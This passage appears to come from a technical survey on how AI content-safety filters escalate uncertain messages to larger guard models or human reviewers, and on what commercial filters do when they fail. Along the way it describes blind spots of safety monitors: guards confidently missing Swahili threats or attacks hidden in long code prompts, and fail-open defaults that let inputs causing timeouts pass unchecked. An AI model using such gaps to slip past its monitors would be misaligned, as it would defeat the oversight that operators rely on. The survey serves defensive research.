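Low confidence is a good reason to escalate only if the larger model is likely to do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to escalate when

P(large model right) − P(small model right) > c

where c is the cost of a call to the large model, measured on the same scale as an error. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second judge is always right. The table applies the rule to four messages with invented figures.

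| Message | Small guard's confidence | Small guard right | Large guard right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English request for a recipe | 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Reclaimed slur | 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Veiled English threat | 0.60 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Swahili request for help with a bomb | 0.98 | 30% | 90% | 60 points |

If c is 10 points, the best rule escalates the threat and the Swahili request. A cascade that escalates every verdict with less than 0.80 confidence sends the threat and the slur instead. The larger model doesn't resolve the doubt about the slur, and the cascade fails to escalate the Swahili request, which would benefit most.

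Jitkrittum and colleagues found both problems in image classifiers. When they gave some classes random labels, confidence-based escalation sent those images to a larger network that could do no better. In another test, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and a rule trained to predict when the larger network would be right and the small one wrong learned to escalate images from those classes.

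Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to guard models in *SafeRoute*. They used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the small guard and the eight-billion-parameter version as the large one. They labelled each training example 1 if the large guard was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise, then trained a small network to predict this label from the small guard's activations. Since few examples were labelled 1, they added paraphrases.

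They compared this router with one that escalates when the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which happens when its confidence is below about 0.89. The averages below are calculated from their results on six benchmarks. The times are for one of these benchmarks, the prompts from WildGuard's test set.

| Method | Average F1 | Seconds, WildGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 67.2 | 11.0 |
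| Large guard alone | 75.0 | 50.8 |
| Escalation by entropy | 73.9 | 30.9 |
| Escalation by entropy, after temperature scaling | 75.0 | 43.3 |
| SafeRoute | 75.5 | 25.2 |

SafeRoute matched the large guard while escalating about a fifth of inputs. Temperature scaling lowered the small guard's confidence, so many more verdicts crossed the entropy router's fixed threshold for escalation, and the router became nearly as slow as the large guard. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the large guard, SafeRoute again chose which cases to escalate more accurately than the entropy router on all six benchmarks, but its final verdicts were slightly worse on two of them.

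A perfect router would have reached an average F1 of 82.4, so SafeRoute achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over the small guard. Lee and colleagues point out that the router has no information about the large guard's knowledge, and that it may choose the wrong guard when its training examples are unrepresentative. A router trained without Swahili examples could therefore overlook the Swahili request too.

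### Escalation on a budget

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, add a limit on how often the system may call the larger model. Like Jitkrittum and colleagues, they argue that uncertainty is the wrong signal because it ignores whether the larger model would correct the verdict. They define the value of escalating an input as

value = (larger model's probability for the correct label) − (small model's probability for the correct label)

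If the larger model gives the correct label 0.9 and the small one gives it 0.2, the value is 0.7. A negative value means escalation would make the verdict worse. Computing the value requires the correct label, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict the value from the same activations as the first.

The system escalates when the predicted value exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, it tests candidates on held-out inputs, from strictest to loosest, and stops when it cannot show statistically that a candidate keeps the escalation rate within the budget. It then picks the candidate with the best results from those that passed. With the settings used, the chance of choosing a threshold whose escalation rate exceeds the budget is at most 10%.

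The experiments used four datasets: online chat, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and tool use. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, which is related to detecting harm but not the same. The strong larger model was Gemma 3 (27B). Llama 3.2 (1B), a deliberately weak alternative, was often worse than the probe it was supposed to correct. The table shows the improvement at a budget of 35% over a method that escalates the most uncertain inputs in each batch.

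| Second model | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | +4.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Weak | +4.4 points | +6.6 points |

With the weak model and a budget of 80%, the uncertainty method used the whole budget, while the new method stopped at about 35% and was more accurate. The guarantee also held in a test on 500 random splits of the data. With a budget of 30%, the full method exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with the strong model and 4% with the weak one.

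The method can instead guarantee a minimum accuracy while escalating as few cases as possible. With a target of 80%, it missed the target in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a threshold chosen simply by its observed accuracy. In about a third of trials, however, the method could not certify any threshold.

Part of the value probe's advantage over uncertainty may come from extra information. The safety probe was trained on synthetic conversations, but the value probe was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test. A company has no such examples for a language or format it did not anticipate. Even with these examples, the predicted values for the strong model had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values. The budget guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it could fail if unfamiliar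 traffic suddenly rises.

### Confident mistakes stay with the small guard

An example from the same study shows how a cascade based on uncertainty can fail. A user asks a chatbot how best to damage someone's car, and the chatbot explains how to puncture a tyre. The probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes, so it ranked only 100th by uncertainty in a batch of 128. With a 20% budget, only the 25 or so most uncertain conversations go to the larger model. This one was not among them, although the larger model would have classified it correctly. The value probe did flag it for escalation.

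Thin training data can cause many such mistakes at once. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts, often with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. The larger model could have caught almost all the attacks the probe missed, but a cascade with that probe would probably have escalated few of them, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over so much harmless code. The researchers instead changed the probe to use the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and this version missed 3%.

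Some guards produce almost no intermediate scores, which leaves little to escalate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Escalating everything in between would send about one verdict in 500 to the larger model. A cascade can instead escalate inputs that look suspicious, as the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does, but it would still miss a Swahili threat that the first stage scores as harmless.

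Training can make the small model less confident when it is wrong. *GATEKEEPER* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) continues training a small model on labelled examples, rewarding high confidence on those it gets right and equal probabilities across the possible answers on those it gets wrong. This improved the choice of which inputs to pass to the larger model for image, language and vision-language models, but sometimes made the small model less accurate. The training directly addresses only mistakes on the training examples, though the effect may spread to similar inputs.

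Pham and colleagues provide some evidence that the benefits of calibration training can extend to unfamiliar formats. They set a confidence threshold for their retrained guard on development data, then applied it to the three unfamiliar formats. The guard kept between 73% and 78% of cases and deferred the rest. A version without calibration training had a high F1 on the cases it kept, but it kept far fewer, so it would have sent much more work to the larger model or to reviewers.

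### Whether the larger model has the missing knowledge

Escalating the right cases doesn't help if the larger model makes the same mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues state the usual assumption that the small model probably shares the large model's errors, while the large model may avoid some of the small one's. Lee and colleagues' results let us check this on WildGuard's prompts, because a perfect router fails only where both guards are wrong. The table gives shares of the harmful prompts, and its last column shows the share both guards would miss if their mistakes were independent.

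| Large guard | Small guard misses | Large guard misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 31.0% | 34.7% | 24.8% | 10.8% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 31.0% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

The large Llama Guard also missed 80% of the harmful prompts that the small one missed. It missed more harmful prompts overall, and its F1 was higher because it raised fewer false alarms. Escalating prompts to it by entropy therefore lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 69.0% to 66.3% on this set.

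Granite missed only 19% of the harmful prompts that the small guard had missed. But it also flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for the large Llama Guard, so some of its advantage comes from flagging prompts more readily. With either large guard, the small and large guards both missed the same harmful prompt more than twice as often as expected by chance. Some of these shared misses may occur because the guards' policies differ from WildGuard's labels, rather than because the guards lacked training examples.

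A larger model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that general language models often give the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

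Guards trained on the same safety data can miss the same kinds of harmful input, even if one is larger. Feng and colleagues trained all their guards on the same restricted data, and even escalating every conversation to their 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard would have missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones. Relevant training examples can matter more than model size. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that guards trained on multilingual safety data substantially outperformed general multilingual models many times larger, with only the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 coming close. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also reports that larger guards were not always better across different areas of risk.

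There is direct but limited evidence for Swahili. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated the user's request in 1,220 steps from AI agents' work and left the tool calls and results unchanged. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic, beyond the share changed by harmless edits to spacing.

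Qwen 3.5 (9B) caught 3.1 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Swahili instead of English, while Qwen 3.8 (27B) caught just as many. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more lost recall in any language, though several blocked more harmless steps. A larger guard could therefore help if the small one passed it the right steps. However, the attacks stayed in English, so the test does not show that larger guards recognise a threat written in Swahili. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability is not evidence of how well it reads Swahili.

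If the larger model does know more, a novelty detector could trigger the handoff when confidence fails to. In the earlier example with 100,000 harmless conversations, 2,000 of them in Swahili, the Mahalanobis combination raised about 2,950 false alarms. Sending them all to a guard that costs 20 per input would raise the cascade's average cost per input from 3 to about 3.6. That increase is small compared with the harm of blocking almost every Swahili speaker.

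If the larger model has the same gap, the call is wasted and a second wrong verdict may look like confirmation. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) uses the overlap in the models' errors by letting the small model abstain at once when the large one would probably abstain too. On six general benchmarks, this cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. The equivalent for a Swahili message that neither guard can judge is to send it straight to a person who reads Swahili.

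## Passing doubtful cases to human reviewers

A person who reads Swahili can judge a message that neither guard can, but reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day and its filter escalates 1% of them. Reviewers would then have 100,000 messages to check each day. If each person completes 800, the service needs 125 reviewers working every day.

The figure of 800 messages a day per reviewer is the least certain of these numbers. It allows 36 seconds per message in an eight-hour day. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, estimate that a difficult wildlife photo takes 5 to 10 seconds. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checking AI-written sentences against web sources completed only about 13 to 25 an hour. At that speed, the same queue would need 500 to 960 people.

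Large platforms have far less review capacity per message. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. At 800 reviews a day each, with no days off, those reviewers could see about 0.6% of posts.

A novelty detector alone could fill the review queue. If 2% of the ten million messages are harmless Swahili and the detector flags 98.4% of them, as in MOOD, the service would need 246 reviewers who read Swahili. After the repair with 20 examples, it would need 19.

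### A threshold that moves with the queue

Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost per review, but in a busy queue each new message delays the messages behind it. In the earlier example, a review cost 0.5 and was the best option for harm probabilities between 0.025 and 0.5. If delays raise the effective cost of a review to 0.8, that range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.2. Above a cost of about 0.95, no message is worth reviewing.

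Lykouris and Weng build this effect into a model of content moderation. Each post belongs to a type that the filter can recognise. The filter keeps or removes the post at once, then decides whether to put it in the review queue as well. A wrong verdict does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime ends. The filter sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from the filter's better verdict, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K × longest lifetime), where K is the number of types.

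Suppose there are four types of post, all with a lifetime of 10,000 periods, so β is 0.005. A wrong verdict causes a loss of 1 per period. Half the posts of one type are harmful, so r is 0.5, and the filter queues them as long as no more than 25 are waiting. One in ten posts of another type is harmful, so r is 0.1 and the limit is 5.

If a filter sends no posts to human reviewers, none of its mistakes are corrected. Sending every post also fails if posts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, because the queue grows until most posts expire before anyone sees them. Lykouris and Weng prove that the excess loss from either policy can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime, while under the rule they propose it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime.

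The rule depends on how harmful each type of post is, which the filter doesn't know for unfamiliar content. A common remedy is to give unknown types an optimistic estimate of how much a review would help, so that they enter the queue more easily. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the videos have short lifetimes and start arriving only when many texts are already waiting. The system always takes the next post from the longer queue, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the filter estimates the videos' average harm as zero and keeps them all.

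Their solution is a separate priority queue for posts whose labels could prevent many later mistakes. It holds one post at a time, so it cannot crowd out the reviewers' other work. A Swahili message could enter this queue even if it was probably harmless, because its label would help the filter judge later Swahili messages more accurately. This is a good reason to report unfamiliarity separately from the probability of harm.

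### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Checking verdicts that were already right wastes reviewers' time. Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The second model's inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the first answer was "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". After an inconclusive answer, the system prompts the language model again and allows only yes or no, so that the second model has a verdict to check.

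They tested the system on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. To choose the threshold for escalation, they estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of an error from customers who would leave. A review came to 0.64 of the cost of an error. Their formula for the total is

cost = c_error × missed errors + (c_review − c_error) × caught errors + c_review × needless reviews

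For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the paper reports a cost of $38, which is 71% less than the $132 for the best simple confidence signal. But $38 is too low, because the 148 reviews alone cost $89 at about $0.60 each. The formula credits each caught error twice, by leaving it out of the first term and also subtracting its cost in the second. The table adds a total, calculated from the paper's figures, that counts the cost of each review and each missed error once.

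| Method | Reviews | Errors caught (of 135) | Reported cost | Plain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple signal | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $229 |
| Second model | 148 | about 95 | $38 | about $127 |

On the plain count, the second model did only as well as never reviewing anything, and no other language model in the study did better on either dataset. At these prices, a review is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong.

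The second model is still much better at choosing cases. About 64% of the verdicts it escalated were wrong, compared with 31% for the simple signal. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the total cost of using the second model would fall to about $52, compared with $127 for never reviewing. Missing a request for help with a bomb does far more harm than losing a customer, so reviewing could easily be worthwhile in a safety filter. However, the second model learned from labelled items in the same datasets as the test, and the results do not show how well it would choose among unfamiliar messages.

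### Attaching a reason to the escalation

The service can also use the two inconclusive answers to decide how to handle a case. Suppose 4,000 of the day's 100,000 escalations are replies that decline a dangerous request but show the user how to search for the answer. If the policy does not cover such replies, five reviewers will spend the whole day on them and probably reach different verdicts. One policy decision would settle all 4,000 and the next day's as well. If a message is unclear because its context is missing, the service could instead send it to an experienced reviewer who can see the rest of the conversation.

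Bachar and colleagues propose sending doubtful cases to human reviewers but did not test this. They found that removing the two inconclusive answers from the second model's inputs raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, although fewer than 5% of cases received an inconclusive answer.

The language model might choose "inconclusive evidence" for the Swahili message, which would send the message to a senior reviewer who may not read Swahili. A third reason, such as "unfamiliar language", would send it to a reviewer who does and mark the verdict as useful for training.

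Telling reviewers why a case was escalated is different from giving them an argument about how to decide it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends giving reviewers arguments on hard cases and highlighting the relevant policy clauses to save them effort. Experiments with human raters suggest that such arguments can do harm when the model is wrong.

### How people respond to a deferral

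An early study, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021), simulated a moderator who was always right instead of testing real people. It compared sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores to review with sending those whose scores were closest to 0.5. At a small review budget, the share of reviewed comments that the model had misjudged was more than 30 percentage points higher with the second method. That method also gave better overall results when a model trained on Wikipedia discussions was used on news comments, although on those comments its advantage in finding mistakes disappeared at a smaller review budget.

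If the moderator is always right, the gain in accuracy equals the share of comments reviewed times the share of those that the model got wrong. For real reviewers, the formula becomes

gain = share escalated × (reviewers' accuracy − filter's accuracy on the same cases)

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences were factually correct. It was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing those sentences, about 15% of the total, to the raters raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

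The researchers then varied what raters saw. Evidence in the form of search results and quotations from sources helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they followed it even when it was wrong. Combining the AI with raters who saw only the evidence reached 91.3% accuracy, but some of that improvement may come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

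What reviewers are told about a deferral also affects their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people photos from wildlife cameras and asked whether an animal was present. An AI had deferred on every photo, and the researchers chose the photos so that its underlying predictions were right exactly half the time. People were right 58.4% of the time without any message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time.

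A deferral had a worse effect on doctors and other clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients who had trouble breathing and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have any of three conditions. The AI gave a prediction for some conditions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician for others. The table covers the conditions on which the AI would defer. About 89% of its predictions for these conditions were wrong.

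| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

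A content reviewer could make the same mistake, looking less carefully for threats when a guard flags a message for insults and defers on threats. A notice reading "No judgment made on threats; check this yourself" might help, but the clinicians' results show that an instruction alone may not be enough.

Abstaining can also change how people treat a system's other verdicts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For roughly half of them, the adviser withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. This raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2% to 53.3% among people who considered themselves experts. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. More acceptance was an improvement here because the advice was always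 sound, but it might not be with a guard that makes confident mistakes on Swahili.

### Whether reviewers know more than the filter

Human review does not help if people struggle with the same cases as the AI. In the wildlife experiment, people who did not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photos it had classified correctly, but on 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Passing them the AI's mistakes would have corrected about half, which is no better than guessing.

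The result of passing on Swahili messages depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer reads Swahili. A reviewer who does can probably judge them much better than an English guard can. One who doesn't can only guess or use machine translation, which may lose the slang or coded wording that made a message harmful. Overall accuracy could hide this problem, because if five of 1,000 Swahili messages are harmful, a reviewer who approves all of them without understanding them is right 99.5% of the time.

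That reviewer should be able to decline to judge a message, and the interface should not discourage this. Jain and colleagues gave raters a "can't confidently assess" option but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 863 people, AI advice made participants much less willing to suspend judgment. The advice also lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points, or by 11 points when the researchers added stakes. A reviewer who sees the guard's "safe" next to a Swahili message may therefore approve it instead of admitting that they cannot read it.

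Some unfamiliar cases are new to everyone. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only draw on the past, so communities still need people to deliberate, hear appeals and interpret shared values. People have an advantage in these cases because they can decide what the rule should be, though a single reviewer with 36 seconds per message usually lacks the authority to do so.

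### Whether the verdicts return to the training data

Sending a doubtful message to a reviewer fixes one verdict, but training the filter on the reviewer's decision could fix many. Lykouris and Weng quote Meta as saying that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Even then, the filter learns only from the messages it escalates. If it confidently passes threats written in Swahili, no reviewer labels them, and the next version will miss them too. Reviewers would catch some of these mistakes if they also checked a small random sample of passed messages.

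Other systems use the feedback more narrowly. Fanconi and van der Schaar's *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a cascade that goes from a small model to a large one and then to a person. The system uses the person's answers to adjust the thresholds for the next escalation. This can improve the balance between cost and errors, but neither model learns from the answers, so neither gets better at understanding Swahili.

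If reviewers see the filter's verdict first and tend to agree with it, their labels can also carry the filter's mistakes back into its training. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes having a language model and a person rate the same content, with more human raters brought in after a confident disagreement. If the first person rates without seeing the model's answer, the label is independent of it. This arrangement takes more of the reviewers' time, and it still fails if none of them can read the message.

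How much labelling is needed depends on what the service wants to fix. One Swahili reader, spending 36 seconds on each message, could check 20 harmless messages in 12 minutes, which is enough for the detector repair in MOOD. Teaching the guard to recognise harmful Swahili messages also requires harmful examples. If five messages in 1,000 are harmful, finding 20 means reading about 4,000 messages, or five days' work for one person.

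## What deployed products do when a filter is unsure

Many companies buy or download a filter instead of training one. They can send uncertain cases to a larger model or a reviewer only if the filter's output indicates uncertainty. They also inherit the vendor's choice of what happens when the filter returns nothing.

### Labels, scores and severities

Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 searches the guard's reply for the word "unsafe". If the word is missing, the message passes, so an empty or garbled reply would count as safe. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* documents the opposite rule for Alibaba's guard. If the wrapper finds no severity label in the reply, it blocks the message and records a parsing failure. A company that switched from one guard to the other would reverse its treatment of garbled output, perhaps without noticing.

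The wrapper also returns a score for Qwen3Guard, but the score is just the label converted to a number: 0 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 1 for "unsafe". A developer could easily mistake the 0.5 for a 50% probability of harm. By default, the wrapper blocks messages labeled "controversial". On OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, Mozilla.ai measured a false positive rate of 81% for Qwen3Guard and 13% for Llama Guard. Mozilla.ai does not report how much of that gap comes from "controversial" verdicts.

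OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, and suggests using the results to route messages to human review. A customer could calibrate these scores and then apply Chow's rule to them. OpenAI warns that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

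A score of 0 can also mean that the service did not check. Seven of the categories, including harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. For an image sent without text, the service returns 0 in all seven. A separate field lists the kinds of input each score applies to, but a customer who overlooks it could think the service had checked the image for these harms and found none.

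A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, shows such a result for an image. The image scored zero in exactly those seven categories and was flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, so the threshold for a flag is not simply 0.5. OpenAI's guide lists no thresholds, so a customer cannot work out how close an unflagged message came to being flagged.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. Microsoft's *QuickStart* describes the rating as 0, 2, 4 or 6, or any whole number from 0 to 7 if the customer asks for finer levels. The rating measures how serious the content is, not how sure the model is. A 2 is accurate for a message that is certainly a mild insult, but a message that might be either a joke or a death threat could also get a 2, and the output has no confidence field to distinguish them.

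### A check that can return "cannot judge"

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which have explicit results for cases they cannot decide. The checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as who may take parental leave, and do not look for harmful content.

Suppose an employee writes, "I have worked here full-time for two years. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. The check has three steps:

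1. Several language models translate the exchange into logical statements: full-time is true, months employed is 24, eligible is true.
2. The system compares the translations. If they disagree too much, it returns "ambiguous" and stops.
3. Otherwise, it tests the claim against the rules. If the rules make full-time employees eligible after 12 months, the answer is valid.

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* lists seven possible results. Four of them mean that the system could not reach a judgment:

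| Result | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about what the text means | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the system's processing limits | Split the text, or tell the user that the system could not verify the answer |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict each other, or the company's rules do | Ask the user to clarify, and check the rules if the result persists |
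| No translations | Nothing in the text matches the terms in the rules | Send the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

The ambiguous result is based on disagreement between models, as in the ensembles of guards, but the customer also receives up to two competing translations and examples of how they differ in practice, which help diagnose the cause. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists several causes. The user may have written something vague, such as "Can they take leave?". Or the company may have defined two variables for length of employment, so that some models use one and some use the other. Only the first calls for asking the user a question. To fix the second, the company should merge the variables.

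Customers can lower the level of agreement the system requires, which reduces ambiguous results but increases wrong translations. They also see a confidence score between 0 and 1, which AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* defines as certainty about the translation. A high score therefore doesn't show that the chatbot's answer follows the rules.

"No translations" is the result closest to a report of unfamiliar input, but it measures a mismatch with the company's rules rather than with the models' training data. It can occur because the text is irrelevant, like a question about the weather, or because the rules lack a variable for something that matters. Sending the answer unchecked is reasonable only when the text is irrelevant.

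AWS's sample code for combining several findings can hide a "no translations" result. It ranks "too complex" and "ambiguous" as the worst findings but treats "no translations" as better than "valid", so an answer with one valid finding and one untranslatable one counts as valid overall.

Even a valid result covers only the parts that the models translated. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. The output lists untranslated passages separately, so developers can look for them. The checks support only US English, and none of the seven possible results is specifically for text in another language.

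### When no verdict arrives

A filter can also fail to give a usable result because it is down, too slow or returning nonsense, so the product needs a default for these cases. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI by default lets the request complete without filtering and puts an error message where the filter's results would be. Microsoft advises developers to check for that error. When OpenAI's moderation fails, it also returns an error object in place of scores. The language model has still written its answer, and the customer's software has to either show or withhold it.

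LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many language models, supports guards from several vendors. Their defaults differ, as LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Vigil Guard* show. Fiddler's guard for LiteLLM has separate settings for two kinds of failure.

| Filter | What went wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's filter | Down or too slow | Allow, with an error in the response |
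| Gray Swan Cygnal | Timeout, error or malformed score | Allow, and log the failure |
| Prisma AIRS | Service unavailable (the timeout is 10 seconds) | Block |
| Vigil Guard | Service unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler | Service unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler | Service reachable, but an internal check fails | Allow |

None of these defaults holds the message for a reviewer. All four guards on the gateway let the customer change the default.

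Whether to allow or block messages when the filter gives no verdict depends mostly on how bad it is to miss a harmful one. Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the filter fails at random on 0.1% of messages. About 10,000 messages then get no verdict, and about ten of them are harmful. With the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule (20 for a missed harmful message and 1 for a false alarm), allowing them all gives a total penalty of 200, and blocking them all gives 9,990. Blocking is better only if the penalty for a missed harmful message is about 1,000 or more. A penalty that high is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for an insult.

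But failures aren't always random. If an attacker finds a kind of input that makes the check time out, a system that allows inputs by default will let every such attack through, whereas one that blocks by default will at worst refuse the input.

A misconfigured check can also look like a successful one. On two of AWS's interfaces, developers have to mark the text that the Automated Reasoning checks should examine. If they forget, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign that nothing was checked is a usage counter of zero.

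None of these settings helps with the Swahili message. The English guard returns a well-formed "safe" in the usual time, so it doesn't trigger any rule for timeouts or errors.

### OpenAI's rule for uncertain ages

OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when the company was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information. The company repeated this rule in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), when it began the rollout.

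ChatGPT uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, based on signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm, but the account otherwise keeps working.

An adult wrongly placed in the restricted group can restore full access through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says predictions can change, so an adult with full access may later lose it. OpenAI then emails the person and offers verification, and it stops predicting their age once they verify it. The page describes restricting accounts that the model predicts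 may belong to minors, and no longer mentions low confidence or missing information as separate reasons.

Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers bear most of the burden, because they lose access to some content until they give a company a picture of their face or an identity document. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes asking for ID as a privacy compromise for adults, but a worthwhile one. OpenAI also gives up advertising in teen accounts.

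OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how many adults are wrongly restricted. Even a fairly accurate model could restrict many of them. If 900 of 1,000 accounts belong to adults, and the model mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers and correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers, the restricted group contains 45 adults and 90 teenagers, so a third of it is adults.

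The rule is still a good example of acting on missing information. The default leaves the service usable, and users who are wrongly restricted can usually prove their age, for example with a passport. Message filters rarely have such a check. A Swahili speaker whose message is wrongly flagged has no document to show that it is harmless.

Missing information about an account is also different from a lack of similar training examples. A week-old account gives the model little information, even though the training data may include thousands of such accounts. A long-standing account with very unusual habits could supply every signal and still resemble nothing in the data. OpenAI does not say whether its model would detect that case.

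### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests to its more capable models, and the product can pass a blocked request to a less capable model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described the model's safeguards as "deliberately conservative". Anthropic had tuned them for robustness first and expected them to block some harmless technical work.

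The biology classifier was the broadest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It ranks requests from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons), to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks dual-use and clearly harmful requests, as well as a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign.

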